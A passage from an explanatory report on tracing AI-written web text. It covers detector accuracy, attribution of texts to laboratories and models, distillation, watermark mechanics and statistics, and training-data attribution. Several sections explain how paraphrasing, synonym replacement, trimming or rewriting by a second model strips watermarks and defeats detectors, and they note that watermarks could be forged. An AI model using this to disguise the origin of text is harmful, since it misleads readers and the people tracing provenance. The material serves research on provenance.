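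Some detectors need no such training. Binoculars, which He and Govindan used to count AI-written sites, measures how predictable a text is to a pair of existing language models. A program that identifies a text's source can work like a trained detector, but with one label for each laboratory or model instead of only two labels. It can't correctly identify a source that has no label.

General-purpose chatbots can now also identify a text's author without special training. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested models by giving them one text at a time and asking who had written it. The models had no web access and no list of candidates.

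### Was it AI?

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97 per cent of the fully AI-written pieces in a collection of 36,427 essays, reviews, news articles, stories and other texts. Pangram 4.1, a trained detector, did equally well. Carbon wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts that people had certainly or almost certainly written, and Pangram flagged none.

These error rates are very low, but they don't show that Pangram never makes a mistake. A detector that wrongly flags 3 in 10,000 human-written texts would still have about a 5 per cent chance of checking 9,687 without wrongly flagging any. Desai and colleagues also excluded texts in other languages and texts they doubted were written by humans. One of the researchers works for Pangram Labs, which gave the project free credits.

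The results were less clear for 1,000 American news articles published in November 2026, after the release of every model in that test. Pangram classed 812 of them as human-written, and the leading chatbots flagged between 0.5 and 5 per cent of those as AI-written. Nobody has checked who wrote the articles, so some of the flagged ones may be AI texts that Pangram missed.

Edited text causes a different problem, because detectors don't all define AI writing the same way. Desai and colleagues counted any human text that a model had revised as AI prose, including a set in which the model had typically changed only 2 per cent of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only if the changes pass a threshold. The two could disagree about a lightly edited page and both be right by their own definitions. Carbon and two other leading models labelled 81 to 83 per cent of the revised texts as AI prose,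 and 97 to 99 per cent of the fully AI-written ones.

### Which laboratory, and which model?

For the harder questions, Desai and colleagues used 34 models from 11 laboratories, with about 25 stories, 25 news articles and 25 opinion pieces from each model. Five chatbots then tried to name the source. The table shows how often each chatbot was right.

| Chatbot used as detector | Laboratory, if Anthropic, Google or OpenAI | Laboratory, if one of the other eight | Exact model, all texts |
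|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The three best detectors described similar habits for each laboratory's models: hedged claims and aphorisms for GPT, dry wit and quiet endings for Claude, and clichés and invented quotations in news articles for Gemini. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed one story to Gemini 3 Flash partly because the story mixed curly and straight apostrophes, but called the exact version a best guess. A publisher's software could easily remove that clue by standardising the punctuation.

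Opus 5.5's score of 98 per cent is the share of texts from the three large laboratories that it attributed correctly. It doesn't measure how often Opus 5.5 is right when it names one of those laboratories. The table's figures imply that 13 of the 34 models came from the three. Opus 5.5 would then have named the right laboratory for about 950 of their 975 texts, and the wrong one for about 1,260 of the other 1,575. If all the wrong answers were Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, only 43 per cent of the answers naming one of the three would have been correct.

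The verdicts should be more reliable on the web if most AI-written pages come from the three large laboratories' models. If those models wrote 90 per cent of these pages, about 90 per cent of the verdicts would be correct, even under the same pessimistic assumption.

The exact model was much harder to identify. Fable 5.2 named it for 64 per cent of texts by the three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same laboratory instead. A detector can't have learned the name of a model released after its training data was collected, and that data contains little text by models released shortly before. New pages are therefore the hardest to trace to an exact model, and a later detector may do better on the same pages.

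### Why detectors took Kimi K3 for Claude

The Chinese company Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 93 per cent of texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77 per cent of those by K2.6 to Moonshot. But each of the three best detectors attributed nearly all texts by the next version, K3, to Claude. They also misattributed texts by GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, to Claude.

Desai and colleagues suggest that distillation may cause detectors to attribute one model's text to another. A student model can learn its teacher's style along with the content, so a detector that recognises the style attributes the text to the teacher. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and Zhipu of distilling Claude. Detectors also attributed most texts by xAI's Grok 4.7 to GPT, and Elon Musk has testified that xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

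A detector might also guess Claude because it doesn't recognize the real source. This seems to explain most of the other cases where the detectors attributed text from an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) to Claude, since their explanations mentioned few of Claude's distinctive habits. For K3 and GLM-5.3, however, all three detectors noted the same dry wit that they found in Claude's texts.

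A chatbot that has decided Claude wrote a text may then look for Claude-like habits to justify its answer. This probably doesn't explain the habits found in K3's texts, because Opus 5.5 and Argon also attributed about 90 per cent of the older Kimi K2's texts to Claude but found far fewer of these habits in them. A separate statistical analysis of style showed the same change from K2 to K3. Distillation is therefore the more likely explanation for K3, although only Moonshot knows what it used for training.

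If a detector attributes a page to Claude, the writer could therefore be Claude or a model that learned from it. If K3 wrote the page, Anthropic could search its own logs and find no record of it.

A detector can sometimes tell a student from its teacher if it has learned from samples of both. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on three student-teacher pairs of older open models. Random guessing would have been right for 50 per cent of texts, and the classifiers were right for 75 per cent from a Llama pair, 78 per cent from a Gemma pair and almost all from a Mistral pair. An investigator could train a similar classifier on samples from K3 and Claude, but only if they already suspected K3.

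### New versions and changed wording

Developers release new models faster than anyone can easily retrain a detector. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents ATLAS, a method designed for this situation. It identifies the model family, such as GPT or Claude, not the version.

ATLAS starts with one open language model and trains a small adjustment for each family to predict that family's text. Given an unknown text, it checks which adjusted version best predicts each token and averages the results, limiting how much any one token can count.

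A simplified example with two families shows why the limit helps. Suppose the GPT version gives a word a probability of 0.3 and the Claude version gives it 0.2. GPT scores 1 and Claude scores 0.2 ÷ 0.3, or 0.67. If Claude's probability were 0.0003 instead, its score would be 0.001, and the gap between the two scores would be about three times as large. With the standard method of adding log probabilities, the gap would be about 17 times as large, so one unusual word could decide the result.

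Ko and colleagues tested five model families on texts of 90 to 220 words. They trained ATLAS on the oldest of four versions in each family, using news, encyclopedia articles, academic writing and product reviews. The new kinds of text were patents and forum answers, written under different instructions. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

| Test texts | ATLAS | Best other method |
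|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of text and versions | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| New kinds of text | 98.0% | 95.3% |
| Newer versions | 84.3% | 72.0% |
| New kinds of text by newer versions | 74.3% | 65.3% |

New model versions caused more errors than new subjects, so a score of over 99 per cent on familiar models is weak evidence of how a method will perform a year later. Retraining on newer versions would probably help. ATLAS also assigns every page to one of its five model families, so it would misattribute a page written by Kimi.

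The team also tested ATLAS on distilled models whose teachers were already known, and it identified the teacher correctly every time. This is useful for investigating distillation, but it also confirms that a student's text can resemble its teacher's closely enough to mislead someone trying to trace a page.

Modarres and colleagues tested how well a classifier could identify which of eight models from different families had written an answer, before and after they altered the text. Guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. The classifier was right for 81 per cent of the original answers. Accuracy fell to 76 per cent when the researchers cut words from the beginning and end, and to 72 per cent when they also removed the formatting. It was also 72 per cent after another language model paraphrased the whole answer, and fell to 56 per cent when the researchers trimmed the paraphrase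 and removed its formatting, capital letters and punctuation.

Word choice was a much better clue to the source than layout. A classifier that used only words and short strings of letters still identified the source of 54 per cent of the most heavily altered texts, compared with 23 per cent for one based on length, layout and punctuation. This helps with tracing copies in training data, because developers such as the Olmo 3 team lose much of the layout when they extract plain text from web pages. The task would be harder on the web, however, because in the experiment the real source was always one of the eight candidates.

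### Pages without a single author

A page may also have more than one author. If a detector identifies system B as the source of the two reworded headphone guides, it may be right about the wording, but the 47-hour figure came from system A.

Desai and colleagues therefore asked separately who had written the prose and who had come up with the ideas. Their collection included 50 short stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. Fable 5.2 correctly labelled the prose as human in all 50 and the ideas as AI in 49. Three other leading models identified the AI ideas in only 62 to 72 per cent of them. Stories contain many choices that can reveal that a model was involved, such as a predictable plot or a stated moral. The method probably wouldn't help with a single fact that someone had repeated, such as a battery life of 47 hours, because it contains no such choices.

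In *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, Song and Shahabi (2025) show that tracing a page to a model first requires a rule for what counts as a match. They imagine a ledger, a complete record of every prompt a provider's model has received and every response it has given. Under the strictest rule, a provider counts as the source of a passage only if the passage matches its ledger word for word. A looser rule also accepts edited passages.

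If B changed only a few words of A's guide, the strict rule would count A's provider as the source of the unchanged sentences. But B's ledger would contain those sentences too, because B repeated them in its answer, so both providers could claim the page. If B had reworded every sentence, only B could claim the page under the strict rule, though a loose enough rule might still include A. Even with perfect records, someone would still have to choose which rule to use.

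### How a watermark works

A developer can make its model's text easier to identify by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words. Pang and colleagues say that, unlike methods that infer the source from ordinary text, watermarks give a definite answer but require the developer to change how the model works. In practice, watermark detectors also make mistakes, although the developer can estimate and limit how often this happens.

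A well-known method, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, uses a "green list". Before the model chooses each token, the software combines the preceding token with a secret key and uses the result to divide the vocabulary into green and red tokens. It slightly raises the scores of the green tokens, and the model then chooses as usual. The lists change with the preceding token, so the text doesn't favour the same words throughout.

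A detector with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens. It doesn't need the model or the original prompt. Let T be the number of tokens checked, γ the share of the vocabulary that is green, and g the number of green tokens found. Text without the watermark should contain about γT green tokens. The detector calculates how far the count is above that number, measured in standard deviations:

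z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose a page has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green each time, and the detector finds 130 green tokens. An unwatermarked page would average 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. The score is the 30 extra green tokens divided by 7.1, or about 4.2. Unwatermarked text would score at least this high about once in 90,000 tests.

A small change in the odds is enough to produce this result. If green and red tokens would otherwise be equally likely, the software only has to multiply the odds of green by about 1.9 for the model to choose green 65 per cent of the time. The score also rises with the length of the passage. At 65 per cent green, a passage of 50 tokens would score only 2.1, while one of 400 would score 6.

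The watermark is weaker where the model has little choice of words. In a sentence about the capital of France, it can hardly write anything except "Paris". Nor can anyone detect a watermark in a single number, such as 47, that has been copied into another text, because one token is far too little evidence.

Rewriting also weakens the watermark, because the new words no longer follow the pattern. Changing one word can affect the test at the following positions too, since each list depends on earlier text. If only half of the 200 positions keep the pattern, the expected number of green tokens falls from 130 to 115, and the score falls from 4.2 to 2.1. If a second model rewrites the whole page, it may remove the first model's watermark and add its own.

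### Who marks text, and who can check

Google added its SynthID text watermark to the Gemini app and website in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind open-sources AI text watermarking for Gemini*. The other large providers followed in 2026, when an EU rule on marking AI output took effect.

Wprost's *Jak działa magiczny znak wodny na tekstach AI?* reports that Anthropic began watermarking text from new Claude models on 2 August and planned to add older models by 2 December. The policy applies worldwide. In mid-August, Anthropic's help page didn't name any model that already carried the watermark, according to Search Engine Journal's *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship*. Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September, so under the policy its text should carry the watermark. Search Engine Journal also found no specific text-marking policies from Meta or Microsoft,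 although both had signed the EU's voluntary code on the subject.

OpenAI announced its own watermark, textGrain, on 5 October. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* reports that the watermark would reach ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU over the following weeks. Companies that use OpenAI's models through its API can turn it on for some models, but it is off by default, so much of the text that OpenAI's models write for websites may still have no watermark.

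The developers hold the secret keys. OpenAI lets approved researchers and expert organisations use its detector, but doesn't offer it to the public. Anthropic hadn't released a detector when TechRadar's *‘I think that Claude is about to start hemorrhaging customers’* covered its plans in August. Google has published the SynthID code, but detecting Gemini's text also requires the key that Gemini used. An outsider trying to trace a page would have to ask each company separately. OpenAI's detector doesn't reveal the user or the prompt, so even a positive result would identify only the company.

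OpenAI tested its watermark detector at a setting meant to mistakenly flag 1 per cent of unmarked texts. The detector found the watermark in about 80 per cent of 200-token passages and 95 per cent of 400-token passages on subjects such as psychology, but did much worse on mathematics. In a separate test on 400-token passages, replacing a quarter of the words with synonyms reduced detection from 92 to 17 per cent.

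In Desmarais's article *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules*, Xiang Li, who co-wrote the technical report on textGrain, calls the weak results on short texts a "basic limitation" of text watermarks. His team's method gives developers more control over the balance between detection and variety by letting them set how much of the model's freedom in choosing words the watermark may use, but a short passage still contains few word choices.

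A watermark doesn't prove that the model was the original author, because someone may have asked Claude to proofread or translate their own writing. OpenAI says its watermark shows that its system "generated or processed part of a passage", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI plans to watermark ChatGPT and Codex text output in EU*.

Song and Shahabi also point out that researchers normally calculate the error rate for text unrelated to the key, but people who read a lot of marked text may repeat some of its phrases. They add that somebody could try to forge a watermark to make a page look like a company's work, and that existing research guarantees protection only against limited forms of forgery. A model trained on marked text can also retain traces of the watermark, an effect called radioactivity.

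### A small error rate on a billion pages

A detector that works well on one page can produce mostly false positives when used to search the whole web. Suppose a crawl contains a billion pages, and system A wrote one million of them. A watermark detector finds 80 per cent of A's pages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It flags 800,000 of A's pages and almost 10 million others, so only about 7 per cent of the flagged pages are by A.

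A stricter threshold would reduce false flags, but the detector would miss more of A's pages. If it required a score of at least 4.2, as in the green-list example, it would wrongly flag only about 11,000 of the other pages. That score corresponds to 130 green tokens, the average for A's 200-token pages, so the detector would find only about half of them, or 500,000. About 98 per cent of the pages it flagged would be A's.

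False positives matter less when the investigator only wants to know whether AI wrote a page, because AI systems together have written far more pages than any one of them has. If AI wrote 100 million of the billion pages, a detector with Carbon's results would correctly flag about 97 million and wrongly flag about 93,000 written by people, who would still have good reason to complain. These figures assume that the detector performs as well on ordinary web pages as it did on the cleaner test collection.

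Other evidence can make a single result much more reliable. If an editor's emails suggest a 50 per cent chance that system A wrote the headphone guide, a positive result from the first detector raises it to about 99 per cent. An investigator can also combine pages from one site. If heavy editing leaves only 55 per cent green tokens, a 200-token page scores 1.4, which is too low to prove anything. Fifteen such pages together score about 5.5, if the same watermarked system wrote them all and they don't repeat the same text.

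## Can a model's output be traced to the AI-written text it learned from?

Researchers can often find the training documents behind an answer if they have a small model, its weights and all the text it learned from. With a closed commercial model, an outsider can at best show that the model learned from one company's watermarked text, or that its writing resembles another model's, neither of which identifies a specific page. Tracing a model's output to its training documents is called training data attribution, and some of its difficulties come from how influence is defined.

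### Three copies of one mistake

A document influenced a model's answer if the model would have answered differently without that document in its training data. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the gold-standard definition. To apply it, a developer retrains the model without the document and compares the answers.

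Suppose one headphone guide in the training data is enough to make model D answer "47 hours". D's data contains three, A's original and B's two rewrites. If the developer removes any one of them and retrains, D still gives the figure because of the other two. By this test, none of the guides had any influence, although D might never have given the figure if all three had been missing.

The developer can avoid this mistake by removing all three guides together, but must first know which guides to group. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, because three documents form seven possible groups and thirty form more than a billion.

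Another approach averages a document's effect over all groups of documents. If the three guides are added to the training data one at a time, in every possible order, whichever comes first changes D's answer and the other two add nothing. Each guide comes first in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of the credit. This treats the copies equally but ignores that B made its versions from A's guide. If that guide had never gone online, the rewrites wouldn't exist either. Retraining without a file can show how the model's answer changes, but not what other people would have published if the page had never existed.

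Influence is also usually a matter of degree, and training is partly random. Two models trained on the same data in different orders can give different answers. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Prototype Language Models* that attribution methods can confuse this randomness with the effect of a document. Suppose removing one guide makes D answer "47 hours" 5 percentage points less often, while the rate varies between otherwise identical training runs with a standard deviation of 10 points. The developer would need about 50 runs with the guide and 50 without it to reduce the standard error of the difference to 2 points, which is impractical for a commercial model.

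### Searching for the same words

The simplest alternative is to search the training data for the model's words. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, does this for the institute's open models and shows which passages of an answer appear word for word in the training data. Outsiders can't run this search if a model's developer doesn't publish its training data.

A search of D's data for "47 hours" would find all three guides, which is better than a test that rules out each one in turn. It would also find pages about train journeys that take 47 hours, and would miss the forum post saying the headphones "easily do two days". A match shows only that the words were in the data, so D could still have guessed the number, as A did.

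### Estimating the effect of a document

Influence functions estimate what retraining would show without actually doing it. They require the weights as well as the documents. The calculation starts from the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts a text, and from the gradient, which lists how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The influence of a document d on an answer q is:

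influence = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

Here ∇L(q) is the gradient for the answer and ∇L(d) is the gradient for the document. The score is positive if training on the document would make the answer more likely. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the loss on the training data curves as the weights change. It makes weight changes count less toward the score if they would sharply raise the loss on other documents.

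Suppose a model had only two weights, and H was 4 for the first and 1 for the second. The gradient is (2, 1) for the answer, (2, 0) for the first document and (0, 2) for the second. Without H, the first document scores 2 × 2 = 4 and the second scores 1 × 2 = 2. With H, the first scores 4 ÷ 4 = 1 and the second scores 2 ÷ 1 = 2. The second document now ranks higher because the rest of the data constrains the second weight less.

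H has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 4 billion weights, that makes 16 quintillion entries, so researchers use approximations. They also need a gradient for each candidate document, and computing one for every document in a corpus takes about as much computation as training on the corpus again. Ley and colleagues add that most of these methods assume training always ends at a single best set of weights. This isn't true of language models, and the scores can differ from the results of retraining.

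Berdoz and colleagues reverse the calculation. They start with a text a model generated and make two altered copies of the model, one more likely to produce that text and one less likely. They then look for the training passages whose loss differs most between the copies. This avoids computing a gradient for every passage, but both copies must still process the whole training set.

Their models were small enough to test this by retraining, and one had learned from only 2 million tokens of literature. For four generated passages, the team removed the 20 to 100 training passages that each of four methods ranked highest, then retrained the model. The loss on the generated text rose most when they removed the passages chosen by their own method. They also found that influence on style tends to be spread over many passages. A phrase that an AI system uses often could similarly reach a new model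 through thousands of pages, none of which had much influence alone.

A developer could also design a model whose outputs are easier to trace. In the design by Ley and colleagues, each prediction combines a few learned patterns, and each pattern is tied to a set of similar training passages. Tracing predictions to training text was about 500 times faster than with earlier methods using the same amount of memory, and average accuracy was at most 2.5 percentage points below that of comparable ordinary models. But the largest version had 1.6 billion parameters, and the training data was at most 50 billion tokens, less than 1/200 of the amount OpenAI reports for GPT-5.5. The design can't help trace the outputs of models already trained in the usual way.

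### What repetition does to the scores

Many web pages can state the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how attribution methods perform in such cases. They fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so it could have learned each fact only from the documents that stated it. In one task, the facts were functions with made-up names that always returned the same value. In the other, they were rules for sorting objects into queues, for example by whether a vehicle had stalled.

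The researchers then asked the model about each fact in a format that its documents hadn't used, and each method ranked all the training documents by their influence on the answer. If N documents stated the fact, the method's recall was the share of them that it placed in the top N. With 50 facts, a random ranking would score 2 per cent whether each fact had one document or fifty.

On the functions task, as the number of documents per fact rose from one to fifty, recall fell from about 90 per cent to below 10 per cent for a method called TRAK and from 70 to 45 per cent for another, EK-FAC. All the other gradient-based methods stayed below 35 per cent. When the researchers added documents that looked like the question but described irrelevant functions, TRAK's recall dropped to almost zero. No gradient-based method exceeded 32 per cent on the sorting task. BM25, the keyword search method,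 did well on both tasks, but the made-up function names and unusual rule words gave it an advantage it might not have on ordinary pages.

Yu and colleagues blame much of the failure on how the methods treat individual tokens. The usual gradient for a token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the token. If D has learned the battery life well enough to give "47" a probability of 0.99, the factor 1 − p is only 0.01. Less predictable words, such as the name of a shop, can then dominate the score. The methods also average over the whole document, which dilutes the effect of the few tokens that state the fact.

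The researchers switched to a version of the gradient without this shrinking factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with fifty documents per fact, the two changes together raised a simple method's recall from 1 to 100 per cent, while either change alone raised it to only 30 or 35 per cent. Across six methods, the average gain from both changes ranged from 35 to 72 percentage points.

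They also tested the new gradient on an older benchmark by retraining without the documents that each method ranked highest. The new gradient increased the resulting drop in accuracy from 8 to 40 per cent for TRAK and also increased it for the other two methods, so the methods were finding documents that mattered more. Counting only the top tokens made little further difference on this benchmark.

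The main test scores a method on how well it finds all the documents that state a fact, which is what an investigator of the three headphone guides would need. Even perfect recall wouldn't show that a particular document had influenced the answer, because if fifty documents state the fact, removing one would probably change nothing. The test also covers only single-token answers and facts learned in fine-tuning. Even with those limits, the main comparison took about 2,400 GPU hours, though it covered many methods and datasets.

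### A shortlist of possible sources

A short list of documents to read may be enough for an auditor. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) tested whether a tool could provide one when the training text was written by AI. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 wrote 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about made-up people, places and other things. The team then continued training nine open models on these articles, along with reworded versions and decoys, which kept an article's subject and much of its wording but left out or changed the important facts.

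The researchers then asked the models questions about the articles. Their tool compared each answer with the candidate documents, using features such as the answering model's activations. They had trained the tool on other answers whose sources they knew. The table shows how often a correct source was among the ten highest-ranked documents (Recall@10), averaged over the nine models.

| Form of the question | Best ordinary text search | New tool |
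|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| Many words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| Set in a role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Asked indirectly | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 52.2% |

The comparison is strict because the first column uses the best of eleven search methods for each model and form of question. On average, an auditor who read ten documents would find a correct source about half the time, but would usually find none when the questions were indirect.

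Li and colleagues caution that a high rank is evidence that a document supports the answer, "not a definitive causal claim about model training or generation". They didn't remove the top-ranked articles and retrain the models, so the scores don't show what would have happened without them. They also counted a faithful rewording as a correct source. By that standard, the tool would succeed in the headphone case if it found any of the three guides, even if it couldn't tell A's original from B's rewrites. The tool would also have to search billions of documents, including many pages about similar headphones.

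### Testing for a watermark in a model

If A's operator watermarks its text, it can look for a different kind of evidence. Radioactivity, the trace that marked text leaves in a model trained on it, takes the form of a slight preference for the green tokens. The operator can test a suspect model for it as follows:

1. It feeds watermarked text to the suspect model.
2. At each position, it records the token that the model considers most likely to come next. The model then continues from the token that is really in the text.
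3. It uses the secret key to check whether each predicted token is on the green list for that position.
4. It counts each combination of preceding tokens only once and skips any that appeared earlier in the input, because the model might simply be copying a green token from there.
5. It compares the number of green predictions with the number expected by chance.

The result is a p-value, the probability of getting at least this many green predictions if the model had not learned from the watermarked text. The green lists for different preceding tokens are unrelated, so the preference for green tokens appears only after combinations of tokens that were in the training data. The test text must therefore resemble the text the model learned from.

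Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, ran the test on Llama-1 models fine-tuned on about 14 million tokens of questions and answers. A Llama 2 model wrote all of this text, and the researchers varied the share that was watermarked. The table shows the smallest shares for which they report clear results.

| Access to the suspect model | Tester has the marked training text | Tester has only other marked text |
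|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1% marked, p below 10⁻³⁰ | 5% marked, p below 10⁻⁵ |
| Answers only | 1% marked, p below 10⁻¹⁰ | 10% marked, p below 10⁻⁵ |

The test works because it adds up a very weak signal over many tokens. With access to the model's weights, Sander and colleagues scored 225,000 predictions, using green lists that covered a quarter of the vocabulary. At that sample size, a p-value of 10⁻⁵ requires only about 880 more green predictions than chance would produce, a rise from 25 to 25.4 per cent. With access only to the model's answers, they had to generate about 1.5 million tokens, or 15,000 answers of 100 tokens each.

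The trace can remain detectable after further training. In one test, the evidence weakened from a p-value of 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸ after a second round of fine-tuning on human-written text. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) describes a test that requires only a model's answers. For a model fine-tuned on marked data, the p-value in that test rose from about 10⁻⁹⁴ to 10⁻³⁶ after more training on 2.94 million unmarked examples, which is still overwhelming evidence.

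Detection depends heavily on the watermark's design. When the green list depended on one preceding token, Sander and colleagues obtained a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁴ from 30,000 tokens. When it depended on four, the p-value was about 0.04, even though all the fine-tuning text was marked. Using more preceding tokens creates more possible combinations, so fewer of the combinations in the test had also appeared in the training data.

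*TextSeal* (2026) applies the test to distillation, with a teacher model writing out its reasoning under several watermarks, including Google's SynthID. Student models trained on marked and unmarked reasoning improved by similar amounts on school maths problems, so a developer that distils a rival's model can't rely on worse results to tell whether the text was marked.

### False alarms

The test needs step 4, which removes repeats. Without it, Sander and colleagues got an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ in the answers-only test for a model that had not trained on any watermarked text. With repeats removed, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected for such a model.

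Some watermarks are unsuitable for the test because they can produce false positives. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (Fernandez, Sander and colleagues, 2025) reports the test's results for a model that had never learned from the marked text. Two versions of the green-list watermark correctly gave high p-values, 0.93 and 0.76. A method called WaterMax gave a p-value of one in a million, which would look like strong evidence against an innocent developer. WaterMax generates several ordinary continuations and keeps the one with the most green tokens. Another model is likely to predict many of the same tokens because they are natural choices.

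Some secret keys can also cause false alarms, because their green lists may happen to include the endings of many common phrases. Fernandez and colleagues describe a key that makes ordinary text 50.5 per cent green instead of 50. Over 200,000 tokens, that would add 1,000 green tokens, an excess that would occur by chance about once in 250,000 trials if the true rate were 50 per cent. They tried 50 keys for each setting and chose one that worked well on unmarked text. A company accusing a rival should also run the test on several models that can't have learned from the company's text.

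### What the trace can show about web text

A positive result shows that the model learned from text carrying a particular company's watermark, but not which page the text came from. The green predictions are spread over thousands of word combinations, any of which could have appeared on many pages. The result also doesn't distinguish pages collected by a crawler from answers a developer deliberately copied. If system B rewrote A's guide and removed its watermark, a test with A's key could miss the guide's influence.

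It is unclear whether the test would work on ordinary web text. In the experiments by Sander and colleagues, marked text made up at least 1 per cent of a small fine-tuning set, and the models learned from it near the end of their training. In pretraining, one company's marked text might be a much smaller share of trillions of tokens, and the developer would fine-tune the model afterwards. But even a small share of such a large corpus contains far more text than these experiments used.

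Today's models also learned mostly from text written before the large companies introduced watermarks. A radioactivity test can't show whether GPT-5.5 learned from web text written by Claude, because OpenAI's crawl ended before Anthropic began watermarking. Google was already watermarking text from the Gemini app, so a test might find traces of that text in GPT-5.5, but only Google could run it.

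### Recognising a teacher by its style

An investigator without a key can compare a model's writing with that of possible teachers. Ko and colleagues tested one such method, ATLAS, on six distilled models, two students each of GPT, Claude and Gemini. ATLAS attributed between 63 and 94 per cent of each student's texts to its teacher's family. It identified both GPT students even though they had different base models, so their style must have come largely from GPT's text.

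The team then tested commercial models whose teachers, if any, are unknown. ATLAS, which could choose only among GPT, Claude and Gemini, classified 85 per cent of texts by Kimi K2.6 and 94 per cent of those by MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo as most like Claude's, and 91 per cent of those by DeepSeek-V4-Pro as most like GPT's. Claude Fable 5.2, which could name any laboratory, correctly attributed most of Kimi K2.6's texts to Moonshot, which suggests that a text can resemble Claude's more than GPT's and still have a recognisable style of its own.

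To check for poor matches, Ko and colleagues counted the texts that the unadjusted model predicted at least as well as all three family versions did. These made up at most 0.4 per cent of the commercial models' texts, but 68 and 75 per cent of the texts from two comparison models with no reported distillation from the three families. This supports the idea that the commercial models have something in common with those families. However, the comparison models, Falcon3 and Granite 3.0, date from 2024, and newer models may write more alike for other reasons, including shared web data and similar fine-tuning.

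This approach would probably not detect a teacher model whose text is only a small part of a web crawl. That text is mixed with text from many other sources, and later fine-tuning may replace any style the student model picked up from it. Researchers could test this by pretraining several models on data in which 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent of the text comes from one source, fine-tuning them in the same way, and checking at what share ATLAS stops recognising the source. Even if ATLAS worked at 0.1 per cent, it would identify a style, not the origin of a fact such as the 47-hour battery life.

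### What an outsider can do with a closed model

If D is a closed model, its developer can use any of these methods, but an outsider has only D's answers. The outsider therefore can't use influence functions, or the *DataDignity* tool when it relies on activations. Another technique, membership inference, checks whether a model predicts a particular text unusually well. Sander and colleagues found that it worked only when the tester had both the model's weights and the exact training text.

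A's operator could run the radioactivity test through D's public interface if A's text was watermarked when the crawler collected it. A publisher could prepare for a similar test by having a language model rephrase its articles with a watermark, as Fernandez and colleagues describe, and keeping the key. But a site with 10 million tokens would make up 0.0001 per cent of a corpus of 10 trillion, one ten-thousandth of the smallest share that Sander and colleagues tested. The publisher would have the advantage of knowing the exact text, but nobody has shown that this is enough for the test to work at such a small share.

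A researcher without a key could use ATLAS to look for signs of distillation, or search a public crawl for the claim. For the headphones, a search of Common Crawl would find the three guides and show that D could have learned the figure from them. It wouldn't show whether the developer's filters kept the pages, or whether D would have produced 47 without them. The developer would have to search its own training files to check the first, and retrain D with all three guides removed to check the second.

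## Can the path between page and model be reconstructed?

Investigators can usually reconstruct parts of the path, but seldom all of it. Web archives can show that a page was online before a model repeated its claim, and shared mistakes can show that one page copied another. AI companies hold most of the records that would connect these findings, and none of the EU, Chinese or Californian laws described below requires a public list of the pages a model learned from. Researchers can trace a fact much more reliably if they plant it in advance, but this method traces only the planted fact.

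Hohensinner and colleagues describe provenance graphs, which record where data came from and how it was processed. A company can build one as it handles its own data, but an investigator studying the web has to reconstruct it afterwards from records kept for other purposes.

### What an archive can date

Common Crawl and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine save copies of web pages and record when they saved each one. A copy shows that the text was online at that time, but not when it was written or who else read it.

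Two copies of the same page can narrow down the date of a change. If a copy from 3 March lacks the battery life and one from 20 March includes it, somebody added the figure between those dates. A new page has no earlier copy, so its first capture gives only the latest possible date of publication.

Bestvater and colleagues note that Common Crawl collects only publicly accessible pages, so sites with paywalls or logins are probably underrepresented. It also completes a crawl only about once a month, which is too infrequent to show reliably which page came first. Suppose a copy appears ten days after the original article, and a crawler first reaches each page at a random time in the 30 days after publication. The copy will enter the archive before the original in 22 per cent of cases. In the headphone example, the crawler collected all three guides in June, so the archive dates don't show that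 one went online in March and the others in April.

Archives work better for dating changes across the whole web. Bestvater and colleagues found that, among pages published after ChatGPT's release, em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.2 in early 2026, and phrases like "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled. The counts show that these habits spread, but not whether the writer of a particular page was a model or a person who had picked them up from one.

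### Pages that change, disappear or have the wrong date

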